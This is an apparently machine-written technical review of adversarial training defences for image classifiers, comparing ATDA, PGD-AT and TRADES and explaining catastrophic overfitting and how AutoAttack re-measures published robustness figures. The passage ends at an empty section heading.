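TRADES kept a small lead over PGD-AT once both methods had the same weight decay, but ATDA (adversarial training with domain adaptation) did much worse when another group tested it. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reported that ATDA beat PGD-AT by five points on CIFAR-10, although it trains only on FGSM examples, which take little compute to generate. Two years later, the other group used ATDA to train a different network with twice the perturbation limit, and found it barely more robust than a network with no defence.

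### Matching the logits of clean and altered images

FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD-AT, but its single full-size step always puts the altered images at the corners of the permitted region. Song and colleagues argued that a network trained on such a narrow sample would overfit to FGSM and fail against other attacks. Their remedy, ATDA, is based on domain adaptation, which adapts a network to a new kind of data when only a few examples are available. ATDA treats clean images as one kind of data and adversarial images as another, of which the FGSM examples are a small sample.

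The matching takes place in the logits, the raw scores (one per class) that the network converts into probabilities at its last step. For each batch, ATDA makes one FGSM example from every clean image and lowers the loss

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(D) + \mathrm{CE}(A) + \tfrac{1}{3}\big(L_{\text{MMD}} + L_{\text{CORAL}} + L_{\text{margin}}\big)$$

where D is the set of clean images in the batch and A the set of altered ones. The first two terms are the average cross-entropy on each set, and without the bracket they amount to ordinary FGSM training. The first two terms in the bracket compare the sets as wholes:

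$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\|\mu_D - \mu_A\|_1 \qquad\quad L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{k^2}\,\|C_D - C_A\|_1$$

Here k is the number of classes and μ is the average logit vector of a set of images. C is the set's covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of logits varies together across images. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL for correlation alignment.

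The third term in the bracket uses the labels. ATDA keeps a centre c for each class, a running average of the logits of that class's clean and altered images. For every image x with logits z(x) and true label y, the term compares the distance to the right centre with the distance to each wrong one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{(k-1)N}\sum_{x}\sum_{j \ne y}\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\,\|z(x)-c_y\|_1 - \|z(x)-c_j\|_1}\Big)$$

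N is the total number of images in both sets. The logarithm is close to zero when the image is much nearer to its own centre than to another, and grows with the difference in distance when the image is nearer to the other centre.

ATDA also changes FGSM slightly, so that it raises the loss on the label the network currently predicts instead of the true one. If the attack uses the true label, the perturbation carries information about that label, and the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation.

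### A swap that leaves the batch statistics unchanged

Suppose a batch holds two clean images from different classes, with logits (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the network labels both correctly. An attack then swaps the logits, so that the first image has (0, 3), the second has (3, 0), and both labels are wrong. The batch still contains the same two vectors, so their mean, (1.5, 1.5), and covariance matrix are unchanged, and L_MMD and L_CORAL are both exactly zero.

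Song and colleagues recognised this limit, writing that even perfect alignment does not guarantee that clean and altered images with the same label end up close together. They added the margin term for this reason. In the example, with the class centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3), the swap makes the margin term average 3.0, which adds 1.0 to the loss after weighting. Cross-entropy on the altered images penalises the swap more heavily, rising from 0.05 to 3.05 per image. The margin penalty also weakens if the swap persists, because both centres then drift towards (1.5, 1.5). At that point every image is equally far from both centres, and the term falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

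These two penalties apply only to the altered images that ATDA generates, all of which it makes with FGSM. If a single FGSM step leaves the logits of both images unchanged but several smaller steps would swap them, every term of the loss is close to its minimum even though PGD fools the network on both images. TRADES is less exposed to this problem because it compares each image with its own altered version, so the swap would produce a divergence of 2.7 per image, and because it searches for that version with ten steps instead of one.

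Something similar happened with real images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Song and colleagues measured the distance between the average logits of clean test images and the average logits of the same images after a PGD attack. The distance was 5.3 for an undefended network and 0.02 for ATDA, so ATDA had aligned the averages almost perfectly, even though it wasn't trained on PGD. But its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 68.6% under that attack, so at least 16.9% of the test images were classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, though the average logits barely changed.

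Song and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn and found that the mean and covariance terms produced most of the improvement over FGSM training. Both terms have the same value whether the logits are arranged correctly or swapped. The margin term helped on some datasets but not others, and the full ATDA loss did only slightly better than the version without it.

### A five-point lead at ε = 4/255

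On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues trained and tested every method at ε = 4/255, half the usual limit, on a plain nine-layer convolutional network. Their PGD attack starts from the clean image.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.9% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| FGSM training | 86.2% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| PGD-AT | 83.4% | 55.1% | 53.0% |
| ATDA | 84.8% | 60.7% | 58.1% |
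| PGD-AT with the ATDA terms added | 83.4% | 62.2% | 60.2% |

Under PGD, ATDA scored 8.6 points higher than FGSM training and 5.1 points higher than PGD-AT, and it also had higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT. The last row separates the effect of the ATDA terms from the choice of training attack. Adding them to PGD-AT raised its robust accuracy by 7.2 points without lowering clean accuracy. The ranking was the same under a second multi-step attack, which adds momentum to the steps. It also held on CIFAR-100, where FGSM training scored 18.0% under PGD, PGD-AT 24.0%, ATDA 26.2%, and PGD-AT with the ATDA terms 30.9%.

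The PGD attack was evidently not weak, since it cut the accuracy of an FGSM-trained network to 7.4% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. The baseline is more likely to be the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with PGD-AT at ε = 8/255, and it scored 50.5% under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Halving the limit can only raise a network's true robust accuracy, so the PGD-AT network of Song and colleagues, which scored 53.0% at half the limit, was probably weak. Song and colleagues say they set up the networks to work and did not try to optimise the settings. They also trained with Adam, which lowered PGD-AT's score by 4.5 points in the experiments of Pang and colleagues. The comparison was fair because all methods shared these conditions, but it doesn't show whether the ATDA terms would improve a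 well-trained PGD-AT network.

Other results were less favourable to ATDA. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD-AT scored 76.5% under PGD and ATDA 68.6%. Adding the ATDA terms to PGD-AT lowered its score slightly, to 75.5%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ATDA beat FGSM training by 53.2% to 44.4% under PGD but did worse against transfer attacks, which use images altered to fool a different network. FGSM training scored between 78.7% and 83.3% against four such attacks, and ATDA between 75.3% and 79.5%. ATDA's clean accuracy was also 3.7 points lower.

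There is no usable PGD-AT result for SVHN to compare with these, because training failed with and without the ATDA terms. Both networks scored 19.6% on clean images and under every attack. A network that gives every image the same label would produce this pattern, since no attack can change its answer. Song and colleagues attribute the failure to a network with too few parameters, but the training recipe may also have contributed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PGD-AT successfully on SVHN after increasing ε gradually from zero over the first five epochs to stop networks from settling on a constant answer, though they also used a larger network.

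### ATDA retrained at the usual limit

In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) retrained ATDA on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a ResNet-type network. They attacked it with 20 PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random start.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 17.9% | 4.8% |
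| ATDA | 89.1% | 65.8% | 8.3% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 74.0% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| SIM-Adv, their own method | 77.2% | 54.1% | 43.8% |
| PGD-AT | 81.1% | 56.1% | 46.7% |

ATDA had the highest accuracy under FGSM, almost ten points above PGD-AT. Under PGD-20 it trailed PGD-AT by 38 points and beat the undefended network by less than four. Song and colleagues started PGD at the clean image, but the random start used here doesn't explain the difference from their result, because ATDA scored 8.0% when PGD started at the clean image. ATDA also did poorly on the two easier datasets at large perturbation limits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 33.1% at ε = 0.3, compared with 94.3% for PGD-AT. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 23.8% at ε = 0.2, compared with 69.7% for PGD-AT.

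Liu and colleagues had an interest in this outcome because they were proposing a replacement, SIM-Adv. It spreads a multi-step attack over successive training epochs, taking one step per epoch and starting each step from the altered image stored in the previous epoch. Each epoch therefore takes about as much computation as an epoch of FGSM training. Like ATDA, SIM-Adv is meant for users who don't have the computing resources for PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, training took 9.2 hours with ATDA, 7.4 with SIM-Adv and 30.9 with multi-step adversarial training.

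Researchers may tune a competing method they re-implement less carefully than their own, and one row in the table suggests that this happened. "Free" adversarial training saves time by using one gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. Its inventors reported 46.3% at ε = 8/255. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, obtained 46.2% when they reran it with a faster recipe, but Liu and colleagues obtained only 38.6%. Liu and colleagues' PGD-AT network, however, came within a point of the 45.8% that Mądry's team had reported under PGD-20. The eight-point shortfall for "free" training is reason to distrust small differences in the table, but it is much too small to account for a gap of 38 points.

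The two tests of ATDA differed in both the network and the perturbation limit. Song and colleagues used a plain convolutional network at 4/255, and Liu and colleagues used a ResNet at 8/255. Neither group tried the plain network at 8/255 or the ResNet at 4/255, so we can't tell from their figures alone whether the larger limit or the different network caused the drop. Because the limits differ, the original claim about 4/255 still stands. Liu and colleagues blamed the small limit in the original work. They argued that multi-step and single-step attacks find similar images at 4/255, so even plain FGSM training scores over 49% under PGD.

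### Catastrophic overfitting

Research on plain FGSM training supports their explanation and suggests a mechanism. Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy rose at first, then dropped to zero within a couple of epochs. This failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, is far more abrupt than robust overfitting and easy to overlook because accuracy under FGSM rises as accuracy under PGD collapses. In one run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% while PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak training attack rather than to the training images.

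FGSM finds the most damaging change only if the gradient stays the same throughout the region within ε of the image. To test whether it does, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. From then on, the direction FGSM computed at the clean image was almost useless for predicting which changes would do harm a short distance away. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) calls this a form of gradient masking.

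The limit ε matters because a gradient is more likely to stay constant over a short distance than over a long one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network at every limit from 1/255 to 16/255, with five runs each. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training was almost as good as PGD-AT up to 6/255, but at 8/255 it scored 0.00% in all five runs. Because the network stayed the same, these experiments show that a larger ε is enough by itself to ruin plain FGSM training. Song and colleagues used a limit below this threshold, 4/255, while Liu and colleagues used one above it. The threshold varies with the data. It was about 4/255 on SVHN, but training on the much larger images of ImageNet did not collapse at 4/255.

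ATDA takes the full FGSM step from the clean image, which is the version that fails. Accuracy that is high under FGSM and very low under PGD is the sign to look for, and it appears in several published results:

| Training method and dataset | Tested by | ε | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, CIFAR-10 | Song and colleagues | 4/255 | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| ATDA, CIFAR-10 | Song and colleagues | 4/255 | 60.7% | 58.1% |
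| FGSM training, CIFAR-10 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 8/255 | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| ATDA, CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | 65.8% | 8.3% |
| FGSM training, Fashion-MNIST | Song and colleagues | 0.1 | 88.8% | 7.4% |
| ATDA, Fashion-MNIST | Song and colleagues | 0.1 | 78.2% | 68.6% |
| ATDA, Fashion-MNIST | Liu and colleagues | 0.2 | 83.6% | 23.8% |

The Fashion-MNIST rows are some evidence in ATDA's favour. At ε = 0.1, plain FGSM training shows the pattern of a collapse, while ATDA on the same network doesn't. At ε = 0.2, ATDA shows the pattern too. The alignment terms may raise the ε at which catastrophic overfitting occurs without preventing it. This is a guess, because the last row comes from a different network and a different attack, and Liu and colleagues left plain FGSM training out of their comparison, saying that earlier work had shown it to fail. They also report accuracy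 only after training. Measuring PGD accuracy at the end of each epoch would show whether ATDA collapsed suddenly or had never been robust at 8/255. This takes little compute, since Wong and colleagues detected collapses with five PGD steps on a single batch.

Simple remedies for plain FGSM training do have a delaying effect of this kind. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within ε of the image, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 44.0%. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0.0%. They attributed the improvement to variety, because random starts produce altered images throughout the permitted region, while plain FGSM produces them only at its corners. Song and colleagues had given much the same reason for designing ATDA.

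Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running PGD-AT with every altered image pushed out to a corner. It scored 50.6%, against 50.5% for the ordinary version, so training on corners does no harm if a multi-step attack has chosen the right ones. They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the changes smaller. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

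$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical perturbation size is about 7.1/255. With α = 16/255 it is the full 8/255, as in plain FGSM, and the random start didn't help in that setting. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.4% against 45.6% when both were stopped early. Neither remedy works once ε is large enough. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, training still worked at ε = 9/255 but collapsed at 10/255.

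If this explanation is right, ATDA addresses the wrong weakness. Aligning the logits of clean images and FGSM examples does not directly keep the gradient constant around an image, which FGSM needs to find the damaging corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that acts on the gradients themselves by raising the cosine described above. FGSM training then kept working at every limit they tried, up to 32/255, though it took about three times as long. The mechanism is still disputed. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing methods do not adequately explain it, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline that shows the failure.

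### A smaller learning rate made ATDA worse

Liu and colleagues also attributed the original work's good results to a lucky choice of learning rate. They trained ATDA on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the original learning rate of 0.001 and with 0.0001, then attacked the networks with 30 PGD steps.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Under FGSM | PGD-30 from the clean image | PGD-30 from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
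| MNIST | 0.001 | 96.4% | 74.0% | 54.8% |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.001 | 83.6% | 49.4% | 32.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 84.0% | 33.8% | 11.4% |

They reasoned that a smaller learning rate should lead training to the same solution or a better one, so they concluded that the worse result under PGD came from the loss ATDA minimises. The first step is doubtful because a deep network's loss has many low points, and the learning rate influences which one training reaches. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule or the number of epochs can make catastrophic overfitting more likely even in plain FGSM training, which has no alignment terms. One group saw this overfitting around epoch 13 and another around epoch 23, though both trained the same type of 18-layer network with FGSM at 8/255.

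A better version of the argument starts from accuracy under FGSM, which rose on both datasets when the learning rate fell. By that measure training found a better solution, yet the solution was much less robust to PGD. This supports the claim that doing well on FGSM examples is a poor guide to robustness. But it counts against training on FGSM examples in general, and is little evidence about the alignment terms. To isolate the effect of those terms, Liu and colleagues would have had to train plain FGSM networks at both rates. They did train SIM-Adv at both, and it improved at the smaller one, from 90.1% to 92.9% on MNIST under a 40-step attack.

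Chance is a bigger concern here than it was for TRADES, whose rival PGD-AT varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. Single-step training on MNIST can be far less stable. Wong and colleagues trained an older single-step method ten times at ε = 0.3, changing only the random seed, and its robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Some runs must have failed almost completely while others did well. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the random seed could in principle explain the fall from 54.8% to 1.2%. The fall on Fashion-MNIST makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Chance is less of a concern for the CIFAR-10 result, because plain FGSM training at 8/255 failed in all five runs.

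Even the 54.8% overstated ATDA's robustness, because the attack took 30 steps of ε/30 each and so could not move any pixel value by more than ε in total. If it started at a random point near one end of the permitted range, it could not reach the other end. When Liu and colleagues used 40 steps of ε/10 for their main comparison, ATDA scored 33.1% on MNIST.

### Do the alignment terms help when the training attack is strong?

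The failure at 8/255 might be due entirely to FGSM, in which case the alignment terms could still be useful with a better attack. Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by replacing ATDA's FGSM examples with 30-step ones and increasing the weight of the alignment terms from zero. Accuracy under PGD from the clean image stayed the same or fell slightly. Accuracy under PGD from a random start fell more, especially at weights of 0.15 and above (Song and colleagues had used 1/3). Liu and colleagues suggested that random starts break the statistical assumptions behind the terms. Another possible explanation is that their training attack always started at the clean image, so the network was never trained on examples from a randomly started attack.

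Song and colleagues had run a similar experiment with random starts in training, and they too found a slight loss on Fashion-MNIST, of one point. They found gains of about seven points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but Liu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on those datasets. The strongest evidence for the alignment terms has therefore not been retested. It comes from one network per method, at half the usual perturbation limit, with a PGD-AT baseline that looks weak. Retraining PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a modern recipe, with and without the terms, would test it directly.

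A search of online preprints turned up no such experiment, no other rerun of ATDA, and no direct comparison between ATDA and TRADES. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which develops a related alignment defence, compares it with TRADES, PGD-based adversarial training and a logit-pairing method, but not with ATDA. At ε = 8/255, an indirect comparison is enough to favour TRADES. It scored 50.9% under AutoAttack even with the less favourable weight decay, while ATDA scored 8.3% under PGD-20, a weaker attack. That gap is several times larger than any effect of the training recipe on TRADES or PGD-AT in Pang and colleagues' experiments. There are no comparable figures for TRADES at 4/255, where ATDA did well.

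## How much do reported gains shrink under a standard set of attacks?

ATDA's result at ε = 4/255 held up under one independent attack. When Croce and Hein attacked Song and colleagues' released network at the same limit, its robust accuracy fell from the published 58.1% to 56.5%. The PGD-AT network in the original comparison scored 53.0%, and a stronger attack can only lower that figure, so ATDA's lead at this limit is probably at least 3.5 points.

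The retests used AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network, so researchers no longer decide how hard to attack their own defence. For other variants of adversarial training, accuracy under attack was lower than published by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to 40 points.

### How APGD chooses its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD). Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the tester must choose. Croce and Hein measured how much that choice matters by running PGD with 100 steps and five restarts (repeats from new random starting points) at several step sizes. PGD-AT scored between 44.8% and 46.5%. A network trained with feature scattering, a variant that alters the training images in a different way, scored 67.4% with steps of ε/10 and 57.3% with steps of 2ε. Changing only the step size therefore cut its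 lead over PGD-AT from 22 points to 11.

APGD starts with a step size η of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel value from one end of the permitted range to the other. Each update mixes a normal PGD step with a quarter of the previous move:

$$z = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

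APGD checks at fixed points in the run whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it left η unchanged at the last check and the highest loss found so far has not risen since. After halving η, the attack continues from the altered image with the highest loss so far.

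At ε = 8/255, for example, the first 22 steps are each 16/255. If at least 17 of them raise the loss, the step size stays the same. Otherwise, it drops to 8/255. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the smaller later ones refine the best image. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

APGD's new step-size rule strengthened the attack, but changing the loss strengthened it more. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. With the DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, it fell to 50.5% under the same version of PGD and 48.5% under APGD.

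### Why cross-entropy can lose its gradient

PGD and APGD need a gradient to follow. For cross-entropy it is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z are the logits, p the probabilities and y the true class. When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which turns extremely small values into exact zeros.

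Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". Multiplying all logits by 10 or 100 does not change its answer for any image, but it changes the factors in front of the three gradients:

| Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Factors in the cross-entropy gradient, in single precision | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.5 |
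| 500, 300, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest number that single precision can hold, so it rounds to zero and the gradient becomes zero too. The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so PGD does not move the image, and the evaluation counts it as robust.

The last column shows the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{h_1 - h_3}$$

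Here h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient don't change. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, which would also give no gradient.

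Croce and Hein found the problem in a real network trained with a defence that controls the shape of the decision boundary. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. APGD lowered this only to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% with a version of the DLR loss. Dividing the logits by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective. Training can also make gradients misleading in ways that don't involve large logits.

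AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted version of DLR. The targeted version aims at one particular wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)}$$

Here h₄ is the fourth-highest logit. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so the attack tries all of them. The untargeted loss always pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another would be easier to reach.

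### FAB, Square and the combined score

The other two attacks are FAB and Square. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong, and it succeeds if that change is within ε. For each of nine target classes, it treats the boundary between that class and the true class as locally flat and moves towards it. Square makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

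An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, targeted DLR alone lowers robust accuracy nearly as far as all four attacks together. For PGD-AT, robust accuracy was 44.3% under targeted DLR and 44.0% under all four. The other attacks help when targeted DLR misses images that they can break. For example, one defence uses an activation function that jumps abruptly, which makes gradients nearly useless. Against this defence, FAB failed on every image that the network classified correctly, targeted DLR left 32.3% robust accuracy, and Square left 20.4%. All four attacks together left 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported.

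Square was also the strongest attack in AutoAttack on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, where the full set of attacks lowered TRADES's robust accuracy from 95.6% to 92.8% and PGD-AT's from 89.6% to 88.5%. TRADES's lead therefore shrank from 6.0 to 4.3 points.

### Published and re-measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares nine defences on CIFAR-10. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training change how the training images are altered. MMA training is designed to directly increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. Metric learning adds a loss on the distances between the network's internal features. Another defence uses adversarial training but replaces the usual cross-entropy loss. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for every defence except TRADES, which used 0.031.

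| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Published lead over PGD-AT | Lead under AutoAttack | Change in lead | Order reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.0% | 44.0% | | | | |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | +9.4 | +9.0 | −0.4 | no |
| PGD-AT with early stopping | 58% | 53.4% | +11.0 | +9.4 | −1.6 | no |
| Metric learning | 50.0% | 47.4% | +3.0 | +3.4 | +0.4 | no |
| MMA training | 47.2% | 41.4% | +0.1 | −2.6 | −2.7 | yes |
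| Replacement for cross-entropy | 55.0% | 43.5% | +8.0 | −0.6 | −8.5 | yes |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | +13.6 | −7.4 | −21.0 | yes |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | +21.7 | −7.6 | −29.3 | yes |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% | +19.9 | −17.1 | −37.0 | yes |

The leads are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the gaps between the rounded columns. Croce and Hein tested two bilateral networks, and the table shows the one whose score fell further.

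These rows overrepresent the failures, but reversals were also common in the full set. Croce and Hein tested 24 CIFAR-10 networks besides PGD-AT at 8/255, and 16 of them had published scores above PGD-AT's. Under AutoAttack, nine of those 16 stayed ahead of PGD-AT and seven fell behind it.

The two smallest deficits in the table are weak evidence about the loss functions, because the MMA network is much narrower than the PGD-AT one and the defence that replaces cross-entropy used a small 32-layer ResNet. Either defence might beat PGD-AT on an equal network. Network size is unlikely to explain the three largest deficits, which range from 7 to 17 points, because those networks are about as wide as PGD-AT's and only slightly shallower.

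AutoAttack barely changed TRADES's lead of nine points, although later experiments with a shared recipe reduced it to one or two. The older PGD-AT network is a weak baseline under any attack. PGD-AT with early stopping uses the same loss and scores 9.4 points higher. If it replaces the older network as the baseline, no other defence in the table is ahead. (It is also twice as wide as the TRADES network, so this comparison isn't fair either.)

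Comparing published figures also puts authors who attack their own networks thoroughly at a disadvantage. One group trained a network to behave almost linearly near each image, tested it with a PGD variant using 200 steps and 180 restarts, and reported 52.8% accuracy. AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that figure. The network's published score was more than five points below that of PGD-AT with early stopping, but the gap was only 0.6 points when both were tested with AutoAttack.

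### Which falls come from a weak attack?

Changing ε can produce a far larger drop than any in the table. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. Under PGD-20, the network scored 73.0% at ε = 0.1 and 8.4% at ε = 0.2.

Croce and Hein avoided this problem by testing each network at the limit its own paper had used, so changes in ε did not cause any of the falls in the table. The comparison between TRADES and PGD-AT is slightly uneven, however, because TRADES's limit of 0.031 is about a tenth of 1/255 below PGD-AT's 8/255. TRADES's accuracy falls from 84.9% on clean images to 53.1% at 0.031, an average of four percentage points per 1/255, so the smaller limit probably raises its result by about half a point.

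All the networks in the table came from their authors, most of them as public downloads, so retraining can't explain the falls. Retraining could explain falls for three other networks, which Croce and Hein trained themselves because no original was available. Some papers reported scores from only part of the test set. A score near 50% from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling error matters for a fall of three points but not for one of 20.

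Even when the weights are public, they may not come from the checkpoint that produced the reported result. Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for PGD-AT at its best checkpoint, but AutoAttack gave 19.0% for their released network. A weak original attack probably explains little of this drop, because plain PGD with cross-entropy already reduced the released network's accuracy to 20.6%, close to the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. The released file most likely contained the final weights instead of the best ones.

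For the large falls on CIFAR-10, the attack's loss is the main cause. Croce and Hein's results for the separate attacks show where feature scattering's advantage disappeared:

| Attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own test | 47.0% | 56.4% | 60.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 44.6% | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five restarts | 46.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% |
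| APGD, targeted DLR, nine classes | 44.3% | 53.1% | 37.3% |
| All of AutoAttack | 44.0% | 53.1% | 36.6% |

Under APGD with cross-entropy, feature scattering scored 62.0%, more than in its own paper, so this attack alone would have confirmed the published claim. Switching to DLR cut its lead over PGD-AT from 17.5 points to 2.9, and targeting each wrong class left it 7.0 points behind. On the PGD-AT network, untargeted DLR was weaker than cross-entropy. No single loss is best for every network, and researchers who use only one may unintentionally choose the one that favours their own method.

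PGD can overstate a defence's robustness even when it is run with many steps and restarts. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran PGD with cross-entropy loss for 100 steps and 20 restarts on twelve adversarially trained networks. A variant called AT-HE ranked second, with 61.7% accuracy under this attack, but fell to sixth under AutoAttack, with 53.7%.

### When a fixed set of attacks is not enough

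Even AutoAttack overstates the robustness of some defences. Croce and Hein ran the Square attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the network with the jumping activation function. Its accuracy under this attack was 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack on the full test set, so AutoAttack had overstated its robustness by about ten points.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, hypothesised where the defence was weak, and built a new attack to exploit that weakness. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences. Most of their attacks were simpler than the original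 ones and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

A fixed attack fails when the loss it maximises has little to do with beating the defence. If a defence rejects suspicious-looking images, an altered image has to get the wrong label and also avoid rejection. AutoAttack optimises only for a wrong label, so it may keep producing images that the defence rejects. Maximising the same loss more effectively doesn't help, because even its maximum may not give a successful attack. Other defences process the image before classifying it, and an attack that ignores this step follows the gradient of a different function from the one it needs to fool.

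Randomness causes a similar problem. Some networks have a random component and can give different outputs for the same image. Croce and Hein tested six such networks, three of them at two limits. Robust accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine tests, by more than ten points in seven. In the three networks tested twice, the randomness had so little effect that the attacks did not need to account for it. For the other three, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and changed how Square accepted an improvement. Running the standard version on these three without noticing the randomness could have produced a higher score.

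Tramèr and colleagues also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples against the new defence. The network therefore learned from images that were too easy, much as in FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting.

Their thirteen defences covered a wide range of ideas, though, and most used more complicated mechanisms than a changed training loss. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems close to the best attack currently possible. Yang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose the direction of each attack step and ran it from 20 varied starting points. Across twelve networks, the resulting attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did, and by at most 0.15 points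 more on eleven of them. Robust accuracy for TRADES was 53.01%, compared with 53.09% under AutoAttack. The ranking of the twelve networks did not change.

### One attack name, several programs

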